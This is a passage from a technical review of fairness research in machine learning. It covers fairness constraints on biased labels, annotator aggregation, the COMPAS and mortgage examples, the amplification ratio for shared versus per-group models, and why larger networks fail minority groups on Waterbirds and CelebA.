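The recovery also depends on the mislabelling being unrelated to the inputs. In the job example, managers mislabelled 60 qualified people in B. If all 60 had been among the 90 whom the best rule approves, that rule's recorded true positive rate in B would be 30 out of 40, or 75%, against 90% in A. The constraint would then exclude the best pair of rules.

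### Extensions to other data and models

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) let the best rule's chance of being wrong vary from person to person. If e is now the highest such chance, the same conditions guarantee recovery as long as e is below 1/2 and the groups still have equal base rates and approval rates.

Real data also include people whose two possible outcomes are almost equally likely. To handle these cases, Sharma and Deshpande consider a rule that can decline to decide, with a fixed penalty for doing so. If the best such rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it does decide about, constrained training on the biased data makes the same decisions about them. The trained predictor may be wrong about the people for whom the rule declines to decide, so the guarantee is weak when there are many of them.

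They also prove a version for restricted classes of models, such as linear ones. The best model in the class must be fair and must remain the best when the outcome probabilities change slightly, where ε measures how large a change it can withstand. If mislabelling is the only bias, their condition becomes ν ≤ ε/p. With ε = 0.05 and B at 20% of the population, training can recover from mislabelling of up to 25%.

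Sharma and Deshpande also derive a limit on how many rounds of bias the data can go through before recovery becomes impossible. This limit conflicts with their condition for recovery after a single round. Suppose B makes up 20% of the population, e and ν are both 10%, and the data keep 90% of B's qualified people but only 10% of its unqualified people. The single-round condition guarantees recovery, but the limit rules it out after one round.

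### Other constraints and reweighting

Equalised odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Blum and Stangl show that it works as well as equal opportunity when qualified people are missing from the training data, but fails when they are mislabelled. In the job example, the best rule approves 10% of the people recorded as unqualified in A and 40% in B, because most of the people in that 40% are qualified but have the wrong label. Equalised odds excludes this rule because the two rates differ.

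Demographic parity, which requires a prediction gap of zero, has the opposite weakness. If half of B's qualified people are missing, a perfect rule that would approve half of each group approves only a third of the people in B's training data, so it violates demographic parity. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar problems with mislabelled data, but mislabelling alone does not change how many people a rule approves. In the job example, demographic parity leads to the best rule too. Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity confirms this, since it is identical to the one for equal opportunity when nobody is missing.

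A developer who knows that the groups have equal base rates can instead give more weight to B's recorded positives until their share matches A's. In the example, the required weight is 4. Among the people whom the best rule approves, the 36 recorded positives then count as 144, against 64 negatives, so the trained rule approves these people too.

Reweighting can fail when the two kinds of bias cancel out in the share of positives. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are qualified and the inputs identify them perfectly. The data omit two-thirds of the unqualified people and mislabel half of the qualified ones, leaving 50 recorded positives and 150 recorded negatives. The recorded share of positives is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the qualified people have the wrong label, and slightly more bias would make the trained model reject them all. Equal opportunity still works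 if A is large enough.

### Simulations with known true labels

Developers rarely have true labels to test against, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness*. They made the true labels independent of group membership, then generated biased labels from them. In one simulation, they based the data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. They trained a series of classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

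Much of this follows from the assumption that the true labels are independent of group. If they are, any gap between the groups' predictions must include errors. Wick and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that fairness does not guarantee a gain in accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. They add that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the true labels do differ between groups.

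They also propose a training method that uses data on people without labels. It adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities on the unlabelled people. This improved both accuracy and fairness in the simulations. Unlike other fairness methods, it also worked when the bias came from labelling an unrepresentative set of people.

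### When a constraint hurts the group with sound labels

Labels can also be wrong in both directions, at a different rate in each group, as in the coloured-digit data of the next section. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that equalising rates on such labels can reduce accuracy for the group whose labels are correct. In an experiment on the census income records, the researchers flipped 30% of women's labels, and equalising rates then reduced accuracy for men. Men and women also differ in other ways in these data, so the flips may not explain the whole loss.

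Wrong labels alone can create a gap between groups in measured true positive rates. In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, half of each is qualified, and the inputs identify the qualified people perfectly. A's labels are correct, while a random 30% of B's are wrong. Training without a fairness constraint still finds the right rule for both groups, because most of B's labels are correct. But 30% of the people recorded as qualified in B are not, so the right rule's true positive rate, measured against the recorded labels, is 70% in B and 100% in A.

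Rejecting 30% of A's qualified people achieves equal opportunity with the fewest recorded errors, but it raises A's true error from zero to 15% without helping B. If B made up only 20% of the population, training under the constraint would instead approve everyone in B, raising B's true error from zero to 50%. Demographic parity would do no harm in either case, because the right rule approves half of each group, though it would if the base rates truly differed, as they did for the lender in the first section.

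A developer therefore needs to know what kind of error the labels contain before choosing a constraint, and may not be able to tell this from the recorded labels alone.

### Correcting the labels

Another approach is to repair the labels before training. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) use three criteria to decide which labels to change: a model's confidence in its prediction, the labels of people with similar inputs, and whether a change would bring the groups' rates of favourable labels closer together. They report a better balance of performance and fairness than an earlier correction method, especially when noise is high. But the third criterion moves the labels towards equal base rates even if the true rates differ, and a test against the corrected labels would not reveal the mistake.

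Checking a small sample by hand avoids this assumption. Sulaiman and Roy describe a 2023 method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinical expert checks some of the recorded diagnoses, for instance by reviewing patients' charts. The method learns from this sample where labels tend to be wrong and accounts for those errors when training on all the data.

Many organisations instead ask several people to label each case and combine their answers. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that the prediction gap of a majority vote approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows, if enough of them are reliable. For example, if the reliable annotators are right at least 90% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than 56% must be reliable.

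When annotators share a bias, a majority vote can make it worse, because voting cancels out their random errors but not the bias. Suppose each annotator independently gives the favourable label to 55% of borderline cases in group A and 45% in group B. One annotator's labels then have a 10-point gap between the groups. With 25 annotators, the majority favours 69% of A and 31% of B, a gap of 39 points.

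Singer and colleagues' algorithm, FairCrowd, limits the gap by setting a different threshold for each group, with the formula Sharma, Koç and colleagues used to trace the accuracy–disparity frontier. Because FairCrowd uses no true labels, it cannot distinguish a gap caused by the annotators from one caused by a real difference between the groups.

### Rearrest and reoffending

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that biased labels exaggerate the cost of fairness in risk assessment. Their main dataset contains 60,789 COMPAS ratings, which the news organisation ProPublica made public. In this dataset, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk. A logistic regression trained on the data increased this ratio to 2.66.

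The researchers then trained models with increasingly strict demographic parity constraints. The strictest constraint almost eliminated the prediction gap, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. The outcome being predicted appears to be COMPAS's own rating, so these figures measure agreement with COMPAS rather than success at predicting crime.

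A second dataset covers new arrests among 6,216 people over two years. The table shows results for 1,244 of them, with a separate unconstrained model for each constraint. The overall accuracy is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Black people without a new arrest, rated high risk (of 359) | Black people with a new arrest, rated low risk (of 262) | Others without a new arrest, rated high risk (of 444) | Others with a new arrest, rated low risk (of 179) | Overall accuracy |
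|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 63 | 107 | 27 | 124 | 74.2% |
| Demographic parity | 2 | 250 | 1 | 171 | 65.9% |
| No constraint (second run) | 96 | 62 | 45 | 89 | 76.5% |
| Equalised odds | 27 | 133 | 12 | 128 | 75.9% |

The parity model closed the gap by rating about 98% of both groups as low risk, so it barely distinguished between people. Rating everyone as low risk would have been 64.5% accurate. The equalised odds model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy, but it did not fully equalise the error rates on these data. The parity model lost much more accuracy, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the two sets of results equivalent.

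Their main argument is that courts care about reoffending, particularly violent crime, while the data record arrests of any kind. They cite evidence that police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same behaviour. For example, Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. They argue that a constraint that removes only this bias does not reduce public safety. They do not measure accuracy against true offending, because no such data exist, and they accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

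The parity model rated 204 fewer Black people as high risk, a net drop of 143 who had a new arrest and 61 who did not. For this change not to lower true accuracy, at least 41 of the 143 (29%) would have to be mislabelled, meaning that they did not commit the kind of offence the court wants to predict. This is possible if the court is only interested in violent crime and many of the arrests were for minor offences.

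The disparity in drug arrests supports the argument less strongly. If police catch Black drug users more often than White ones, many of the wrong labels are for White offenders recorded as law-abiding. Correct labels would raise the estimated risk for White people, and rating almost everyone as low risk does not fix that error.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar argument about mortgages, based on a 2023 study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A fairness constraint increased the number of Black applicants a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. But accuracy here meant agreement with lenders' past approval decisions, so the fall does not show how many of the additional borrowers would have failed to repay.

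## One shared model or a separate model for each group

A group with unreliable labels may gain from sharing a model with a group that has reliable ones, just as two small groups could gain from pooling their averages. But a shared model must compromise where the groups differ, and it may fit one group better than the other. A developer can find out how much of the error gap between groups comes from sharing by training a separate model on each group's data and comparing the gap under separate models with the gap under the shared one.

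The *amplification ratio* is the gap in error between groups under one shared model divided by the gap under separate models. A ratio above 1 means sharing a model widens the gap. For example, if separate models have errors of 5% and 10% on two groups, and a shared model has errors of 6% and 14%, the gaps are 5 and 8 points and the ratio is 1.6.

"Bias amplification" often has another meaning. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students' answers, uses it for a gap in predictions that is larger than the gap in the training data. A shared model can amplify bias in this sense and still have a ratio below 1.

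### Amplification in balanced image data

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured the ratio on photographs. They built 30 two-class tasks, each with an easy group and a hard group. In one task, a network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. The groups were the same size and had the same mix of the two classes, so neither under-representation nor a link between group and class could explain a gap.

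The ratio was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network from the 1990s. However, the simpler networks in the study were inaccurate overall, and when a model does badly on both groups, the gap between them can't be large.

The ratio can also depend on which groups a developer compares. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with the same number of faces and the same age distribution for each race annotation. The network did worst on faces that annotators had labelled as Black. The gaps between these faces and the other groups were larger under the shared model than under separate models in all but one comparison, while the gaps between faces labelled as White and the other groups were always smaller.

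Using equal numbers of photographs from each group had not produced equal errors, so the researchers tried unequal numbers. Adding 60% more photographs of people labelled as Black clearly narrowed the gaps. Sampling the existing photographs of this group twice as often also helped, but less.

Bell and Sagun attribute the amplification to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Subramonian and colleagues show that amplification also arises in linear regression, where the patterns in both groups are equally simple.

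### A solvable model of two groups

In their model, each person has d inputs, which follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely the inputs vary and how they vary together, and it can differ between groups A and B. So can the true weights w and the noise variance σ². The outcome for a person in group A is

y = x·w_A + ε, where ε has variance σ_A²,

and the same formula applies to B with its own weights and noise. The weights are random. A matrix Θ sets the size of A's weights, and a matrix Δ sets how far B's weights depart from them. If Δ = 0, the inputs predict the outcome in the same way in both groups. The last ingredient is each group's share of the n training examples.

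To represent model size, the researchers multiply the d inputs by a fixed random matrix with m columns. This *random projection* produces m features, each a random mixture of the inputs. Ridge regression then learns one coefficient per feature. The result is a simplified neural network with one hidden layer of m linear units, in which training changes only the output layer.

Random-matrix theory gives each group's expected error in the limit where n, d and m grow in fixed proportion. The formulas depend on a system of equations that usually has to be solved numerically, but they closely matched most simulations with only 400 training examples.

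The theory splits each group's error into variance and bias. Variance is the error caused by noise in the training labels. Under a shared model, each group's variance includes noise from both groups' labels. Bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise. It comes from the ridge penalty, information that a small projection discards, directions that the training inputs do not cover, and the compromise between w_A and w_B. Chen and colleagues instead counted all variation between training samples as variance, including variation in the inputs.

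### Amplification with groups of equal size

Sharing one model can create a gap between groups of equal size, as a simple example that is not from the paper shows. Suppose each group has 200 training examples with 50 independent inputs, and each input has variance 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The true weights are the same in both groups, the noise variance is 1, and there is no projection or penalty.

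With separate models, each group's error is

σ² × (d/n_g)/(1 − d/n_g),

where n_g is the number of examples from that group. This gives 0.33 for both groups. The spread of the inputs makes no difference, because wider spread makes the coefficients more precise but also makes any remaining mistake in them more costly, and the two effects cancel.

As in the earlier example with one input, a shared model's mistakes produce four times as much error in B as in A. The theory gives errors of about 0.06 for A and 0.24 for B. Sharing therefore lowers both groups' errors, but it widens the gap between them from zero to 0.18, which makes the amplification ratio infinite.

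Subramonian and colleagues calculated the ratio for equally large groups with different weights, input variances of 2 and 1, equal noise and almost no penalty. It exceeded 1 for every number of inputs per example they examined when there was no projection, but with a projection it was above 1 for some model sizes and below 1 for others. The inputs in these calculations were independent of one another and none was spurious, so the theory reproduces Bell and Sagun's finding that amplification can occur without unequal group sizes or a spurious feature.

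### Peaks where parameters match examples

Errors can rise sharply when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. At that point it has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, and fitting the noise can require very large coefficients. A bigger model can fit every example with smaller coefficients.

When a group's separate model has fewer features (m) than both inputs and training examples (n_g), its variance term is σ² × m/(n_g − m), where σ² is the noise variance. With 200 examples, this term equals σ² at 100 features, 9σ² at 180 and 99σ² at 198. It falls again beyond 200 features. Researchers call this rise and fall *double descent*.

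A shared model trains on twice as many examples as each separate model, so its gap between groups peaks at a larger number of features. With 400 total examples and more than 400 inputs, the gap peaks at 200 features for the separate models and at 400 for the shared model. The ratio of the shared model's gap to the separate models' gap therefore falls below 1 near 200 features and is highest near 400. A comparison at a single model size could show either approach to have the smaller gap, depending on the size chosen.

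With more inputs than examples, the ratio levels off above 1 as the model grows further. With fewer inputs than examples, the gap under the shared model usually shrinks as the model grows, but it levels off, possibly well above zero. With about as many inputs as examples, the gap grows with model size and stays large.

### Gaps that larger models do not remove

Subramonian and colleagues also studied a minority that makes up 10% of the data. Both groups have the same true weights, but some inputs, which the researchers call "extraneous", vary only in the minority. Unlike spurious features, these inputs help determine the minority's outcomes, but the majority's data contain no information about them.

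In some cases with fewer inputs than examples, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's no matter how large the model became. The gap was smaller when core features made up more of the inputs.

This may be because the minority has too few examples. Suppose 40 of 400 examples come from the minority, and 100 of the 200 inputs are extraneous. The 40 minority examples can cover at most 40 of the 100 independent directions in which the extraneous inputs vary, so there is no evidence about the other 60, however large the model is. This differs from large networks memorising minority examples, because here the data lack the necessary information.

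### When one group's labels are noisier

The researchers derived a simple formula for how the ratio depends on c, the noise variance in B divided by that in A. They assumed equally large groups, almost no penalty, enough features to represent any linear pattern, and fewer inputs than each group has examples. They also assumed that the variance of successive inputs falls off much faster in A than in B. The ratio is then approximately

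c/|c − 1|.

The table gives the errors behind this formula when there are 0.4 inputs per example in each group and A's noise variance is 1.

| Noise in B relative to A (c) | Separate model, A | Separate model, B | Shared model, A | Shared model, B | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | infinite |
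| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 1.11 |

Almost every input varies far more in group B than in group A. B's examples therefore determine the shared coefficients, and B's error is the same as with its own model. A's error falls to almost zero because its inputs vary so little that mistakes in these coefficients hardly affect its predictions.

In every row, sharing helps A by the same amount and does not affect B, while the ratio ranges from 0.11 to infinity. It is infinite at c = 1 because the separate models have equal errors, which makes the denominator zero. Simulations generally followed the formula, confirming how the ratio behaves, but a high ratio is not evidence that sharing has harmed anyone.

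### Colored MNIST

Subramonian and colleagues tested the effect of unequal label noise on Colored MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in red or green. A network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers defined the groups by colour, which they assigned at random regardless of the digit. In the training data, they flipped each red digit's label with probability 0.05 and each green digit's with probability 0.25.

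To apply the linear theory, they used these probabilities as the noise variances. The images in the two groups have the same distribution apart from colour, and the same correct rule, so the bias terms should be about equal. The variance terms for the separate models are about 0.025V for red and 0.125V for green, where V is a factor common to both. With separate models, the gap between the groups is therefore about 0.1V. With the shared model, it should be close to zero, because one rule applied to two nearly identical sets of images makes about the same number of mistakes in each.

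The researchers then trained a convolutional network, a standard type for images, for 80 steps with each of 10 random seeds. During training, the gap between the separate models became clearly larger than the gap under the shared model, as the theory predicts.

The ratio is low partly because the separate green model is poor. When the researchers flipped more green labels, the gap between the separate models generally grew, while the shared model's gap stayed low. The ratio therefore tends to fall as the labels get worse, even though the shared model also learns from those labels.

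A linear example, which is not from the paper, shows how sharing a model can affect each group. Suppose there are 200 examples of each colour, 50 inputs with the same distribution in both groups, and noise variances of 0.05 for red and 0.25 for green. Separate models have errors of 0.017 for red and 0.083 for green, while a shared model has an error of 0.021 for both. Sharing reduces green's error much more than it increases red's, and the ratio is zero.

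These errors measure the distance to the true pattern. If they measured the distance to noisy outcomes, the difference of 0.2 between the noise variances would raise the two gaps to 0.267 and 0.2, and their ratio would be 0.75 instead of zero.

Flipped labels only loosely match the noise in the theory, because flipping labels adds random variation and also weakens the average relationship between the images and the labels. In another experiment, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels in both groups. Larger networks had smaller gaps when the groups shared a model, but the gap between separate models did not tend towards zero. Both gaps should have been close to zero if colour were the only difference between the images and had no effect on learning. The researchers suggest that the two groups' inputs may differ in ways their simple calculation does not account for.

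### Regularisation and training time

The ridge penalty λ affects the ratio differently in small and large models. Subramonian and colleagues examined this with groups of equal size, equal noise and 0.75 inputs per example. They extended the results to training time t using the correspondence λ = 1/t, so a strong penalty represents a short training time.

With a strong penalty, the ratio was close to 1 for models of every size. As the penalty weakened, the ratio usually rose and levelled off above 1 for models with more parameters than examples, and fell and levelled off below 1 for models with fewer. When the number of parameters was close to the number of examples, the ratio could fall below 1 and then rise above it.

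The following example is not from the paper, but it uses the theory's formulas to show the errors behind such ratios. Each group has 200 examples, each with 300 independent inputs, whose variance is 2 in group A and 1 in group B. The groups' true weights differ, with Θ = 2I and Δ = I, and the noise variance is 1.

| Penalty and model size | Separate model, A | Separate model, B | Shared model, A | Shared model, B | Amplification ratio |
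|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong penalty, any size | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Almost no penalty, 160 features | 13.3 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Almost no penalty, very many features | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 9 |

A very strong penalty makes every model predict almost zero for everyone. Each group's error then equals the variance of its true pattern, whether or not the groups share a model. A ratio of 1 can therefore mean that neither approach has learned anything.

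With 160 features, the ratio is low because the separate models are very inaccurate. Each is trained on 200 examples and is close to its peak error. The shared model is much better for both groups, although group A's error is still higher than it would be if the model predicted zero for everyone.

With very many features, sharing one model increases the errors for both groups, especially for A, whose features vary more. Each separate model has more features than examples, so training finds the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, which limits the effect of noise. The shared model has 400 examples for 300 features, so it cannot fit every example exactly, and training does not shrink its coefficients.

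Subramonian and colleagues suggest that large models may amplify gaps because longer training leads them to learn shortcuts that work better for one group. That may happen in real data, but it cannot explain the results of these simulations, which contain no spurious features. The loss of shrinkage is a more plausible cause.

To choose a penalty or training time that avoids amplification, the researchers recommend checking both the ratio and the overall error on validation data, which requires training separate models as well as the shared one. Judging by the tables, checking each group's own error would also help, since neither measure shows which groups gain or lose from sharing.

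### Between shared and separate models

Training a separate model for each group leaves a small group's model with few examples. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analysed a linear classifier for two groups, one of which made up 10% of the data. The smaller group did better with a shared model when the groups' true labelling rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small. The larger group could also benefit from sharing at intermediate dataset sizes, but with plenty of data it did better with a separate model.

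They also proposed a middle course, in which each group has its own model but training adds the penalty

(γ/2)‖W_A − W_B‖²,

where W_A and W_B are the two models' coefficients. The models are separate when γ = 0 and become almost identical when γ is very large. The coupling strength γ has the same purpose as the share c in the two-average example, which set how much of the estimated difference between groups the predictor kept.

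In the theoretical model, the value of γ that minimised the accuracy gap also nearly minimised several other measures of disparity, without reducing accuracy for the larger group. Early results on photographs of celebrities were similar. However, the method needs a separate model for each group, which the law may not allow.

### Limits of the linear theory

The linear theory explains Bell and Sagun's central observation better than it explains the details of their experiments. In the theory, the ratio starts near 1 and usually moves steadily to its final level as training continues, but for ResNet-18 it peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then fell to slightly above 1. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on squared parameters much like ridge, had almost no effect on the ratio, but penalising how sharply the network's output changed with its input reduced it to below 1.

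Making ResNet-18 wider lowered the ratio almost to 1. This resembles the theory's prediction for models beyond the peak when there are more inputs than examples. It doesn't confirm the mechanism, because an image network differs from the theoretical model in too many ways.

The most important difference is that image networks learn their own features, which random projections cannot do. Earlier work cited by Subramonian and colleagues found that random features often fail to learn even a single nonlinear unit. The theory also assumes that inputs are roughly normally distributed with no missing values, and that they vary independently along the same directions in both groups. To apply it, a developer would need to estimate each group's covariances and label noise, which is hardest for small groups.

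Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, studied nonlinear models without such exact formulas. They proved that if the minority contributes little enough to the training loss, each solution for the whole population is close to a solution for the majority alone. In an image experiment with a minority of about 3%, the parameters of the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of their size. This result explains how a network can come close to its final parameters and still neglect the minority, but it does not give the amplification ratio. Bachoc and colleagues consider a general theory of amplification largely an open problem.

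## Larger networks on photographs of birds and faces

When a minority contributes too little to the training loss for a network to learn its pattern, one remedy is to give each minority example more weight. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this works much better for small models than for large ones. On two sets of photographs, making the model larger lowered the average error but raised the worst-group error, in one case from about 26% to more than 60%.

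### The two datasets

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of a forest, a lake or the sea. Most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so the background is a spurious feature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond people from everyone else. Gender is the spurious feature, because few of the blond people are men.

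Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group. *SAGE* (2026) gives the number of training images in each.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
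| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so all four groups had equal weight. Each photo of a waterbird on land then counted about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

For CelebA, they trained an image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pre-trained network and applied a random projection to the output. The projection was much like the one in the solvable two-group model, but with negative values set to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 of the resulting features.

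### Average and worst-group error as models grow

On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero but the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, large models had a lower average test error.

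The large models had the highest test errors on blond men and on waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training image of these groups correctly. They had memorised these images instead of learning a pattern that works on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy drops more from training to testing for minority groups than for majority groups.

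Without reweighting, even small models had high worst-group error, which was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. The large unweighted models had the lowest average errors, at 4.6% and 4.2%. The small reweighted network had an average error of 11.3% on CelebA, so its advantage for blond men came with considerably lower overall accuracy.

### When size helps the worst group

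Photographs differ in many ways at once, so Sagawa and colleagues also simulated data in which they controlled the noise. Each of 3,000 examples had a label of 1 or −1 and a spurious attribute of 1 or −1. The attribute matched the label in 90% of examples, which formed the majority group. The model's inputs were 100 noisy copies of the label (the core inputs) and 100 noisy copies of the attribute (the spurious inputs).

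The *spurious-to-core information ratio* is

r = σ_core²/σ_spu²,

where σ_core² and σ_spu² are the noise variances of the core and spurious inputs. A high ratio means that the inputs reveal the spurious attribute more clearly than the label. The main simulation used variances of 100 and 1, so r was 100.

With reweighting, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, and the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with noise that carried no information about the attribute, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

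They then varied the ratio r and the majority's share separately. Raising either made increasing model size more harmful to the worst group. When the majority and minority were the same size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Small models had a lower worst-group error than large ones only when r was at least 1. Larger models had a lower average error in every case, so the two errors moved in opposite directions only when the minority was small and the spurious inputs were relatively clear.

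### Why the smallest solution memorises the minority

To explain these results, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and many inputs that contain only noise. With enough noise inputs, the noise patterns of any two training examples hardly overlap. The classifier can then memorise an example by putting weight on its noise pattern, which corrects the prediction for that example with almost no effect on other predictions.

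Continued training on separable data leads to the largest-margin classifier, as Soudry and colleagues proved. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest coefficients for which every training example satisfies

y(w·x) ≥ 1,

where y is the label, x the inputs and w the coefficients. Memorising an example requires extra coefficients, so the smallest solution avoids memorising where it can.

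A classifier that uses only the spurious input fits the majority but must memorise the minority. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its squared size can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples and σ_noise² is the typical squared length of a noise pattern. A classifier that uses only a noisy core input must memorise part of every group, so its squared size is at least a multiple of n/σ_noise², where n is the total number of examples.

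A numerical example, which is not from the paper, illustrates this. It has 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority. The core input has a noise variance of 1, the spurious input has no noise, and σ_noise² = 1.

With a coefficient of 1 on the spurious input alone, y(w·x) is 1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. Memorising must add 2 for each minority example to reach 1, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared size, so the total is 1 + 100 × 4 = 401. With the core input alone, the best coefficient is about 0.67, but about 68% of examples still need some memorising, and the total is about 460. The spurious input therefore gives the smaller total, even though it gives the wrong answer for a tenth of the data. With 200 minority examples, the total for the same spurious coefficient would be 801, and the core input would give the smaller total.

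The smallest solution combines the two inputs. The table gives its errors on new examples, assuming many training examples and far more noise inputs.

| Minority share of the data | Error in the majority | Error in the minority | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 39% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 58% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 79% | 4.2% |

A classifier that used only the core input would have an error of 15.9% in every row. As the minority shrinks, the smallest solution relies more on the spurious input, which improves overall accuracy but makes predictions for the minority worse than guessing. The 58% in the third row is close to the 55% in the main simulation, where averaging each set of 100 inputs would give nearly the same noise levels as here.

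Sagawa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the effect occurs under stricter conditions. They assume that the minority has at least 100 examples but makes up at most one in 2,001 of the total. They also assume that the core noise variance is at least 1, the spurious noise variance is at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), and σ_noise² is at most n_maj/600², where n_maj is the number of majority examples. With enough noise inputs, the largest-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. Without noise inputs, reweighted training has a worst-group error below 1/4 as both groups grow without limit, if the minority share is exactly one in 2,001, the core noise variance is 1 and the spurious input has no noise.

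The theorem requires at least 200,000 majority examples and a far smaller minority than the 5% of birds on the "wrong" background in Waterbirds. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible but does not predict the error on real photographs. The researchers also point out that a real network might rely on a spurious feature because it is simpler, even if the core feature is less noisy.

### Why reweighting stops mattering

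The largest-margin classifier does not depend on how the training examples are weighted, because each example has to satisfy the same condition, y(w·x) ≥ 1, whether its loss counts once or 62 times. When a small model cannot satisfy every condition, the weights affect which errors it makes.

The training loss shows how the effect fades. For a correctly classified example with large m = y(w·x), the logistic loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by 62 is the same as lowering m by log 62, or about 4.1. The shift matters less and less because it stays fixed while m grows without limit.

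But m grows only like the logarithm of the number of training steps, so it would take more than 10¹⁷ steps for the shift to fall to 10% of m. Weights can therefore still matter in realistic training runs, especially if early stopping or a penalty keeps the coefficients small. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty on squared coefficients lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. The penalty did not fix models trained without reweighting, and the coloured-digit experiments in the next section show that ridge can even increase reliance on a spurious feature. On CelebA, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error under the strong penalty.

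### Discarding most of the majority

Removing majority examples does change the largest-margin classifier, because it removes some of the conditions the classifier must satisfy. In the table above, cutting the majority to the minority's size moves the classifier from the 10% row to the 50% row. The minority's error falls from 58% to 15.9%, but the overall error rises.

Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded images until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 3.4% of those in CelebA. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small reweighted network, trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. After this subsampling, making models larger lowered both errors on both datasets and in the simulations.

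The subsampled network is more accurate for blond men than a large network trained normally on all of CelebA, but its average error is more than twice as high, at 11.1% compared with 4.6%.

*Last-layer retraining* discards less information. A developer trains the whole network on all the data, then replaces its last layer and trains only that layer on held-out images. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this can improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out groups differ in size. They first suspected that the new layer moved towards the largest-margin classifier for features it had not yet memorised. Their experiments did not support this, because the layer approached that classifier extremely slowly and the smallest margin did not track group accuracy well.

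Retraining helped mainly because the new data were better balanced across groups. Retraining on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training data brought no improvement, while retraining on better-balanced data greatly increased worst-group accuracy. This supports Sagawa and colleagues' emphasis on the majority group's share of the data, but it is also a reason to be cautious about explaining networks by the solution that training would eventually reach, when their training stops long before that point.

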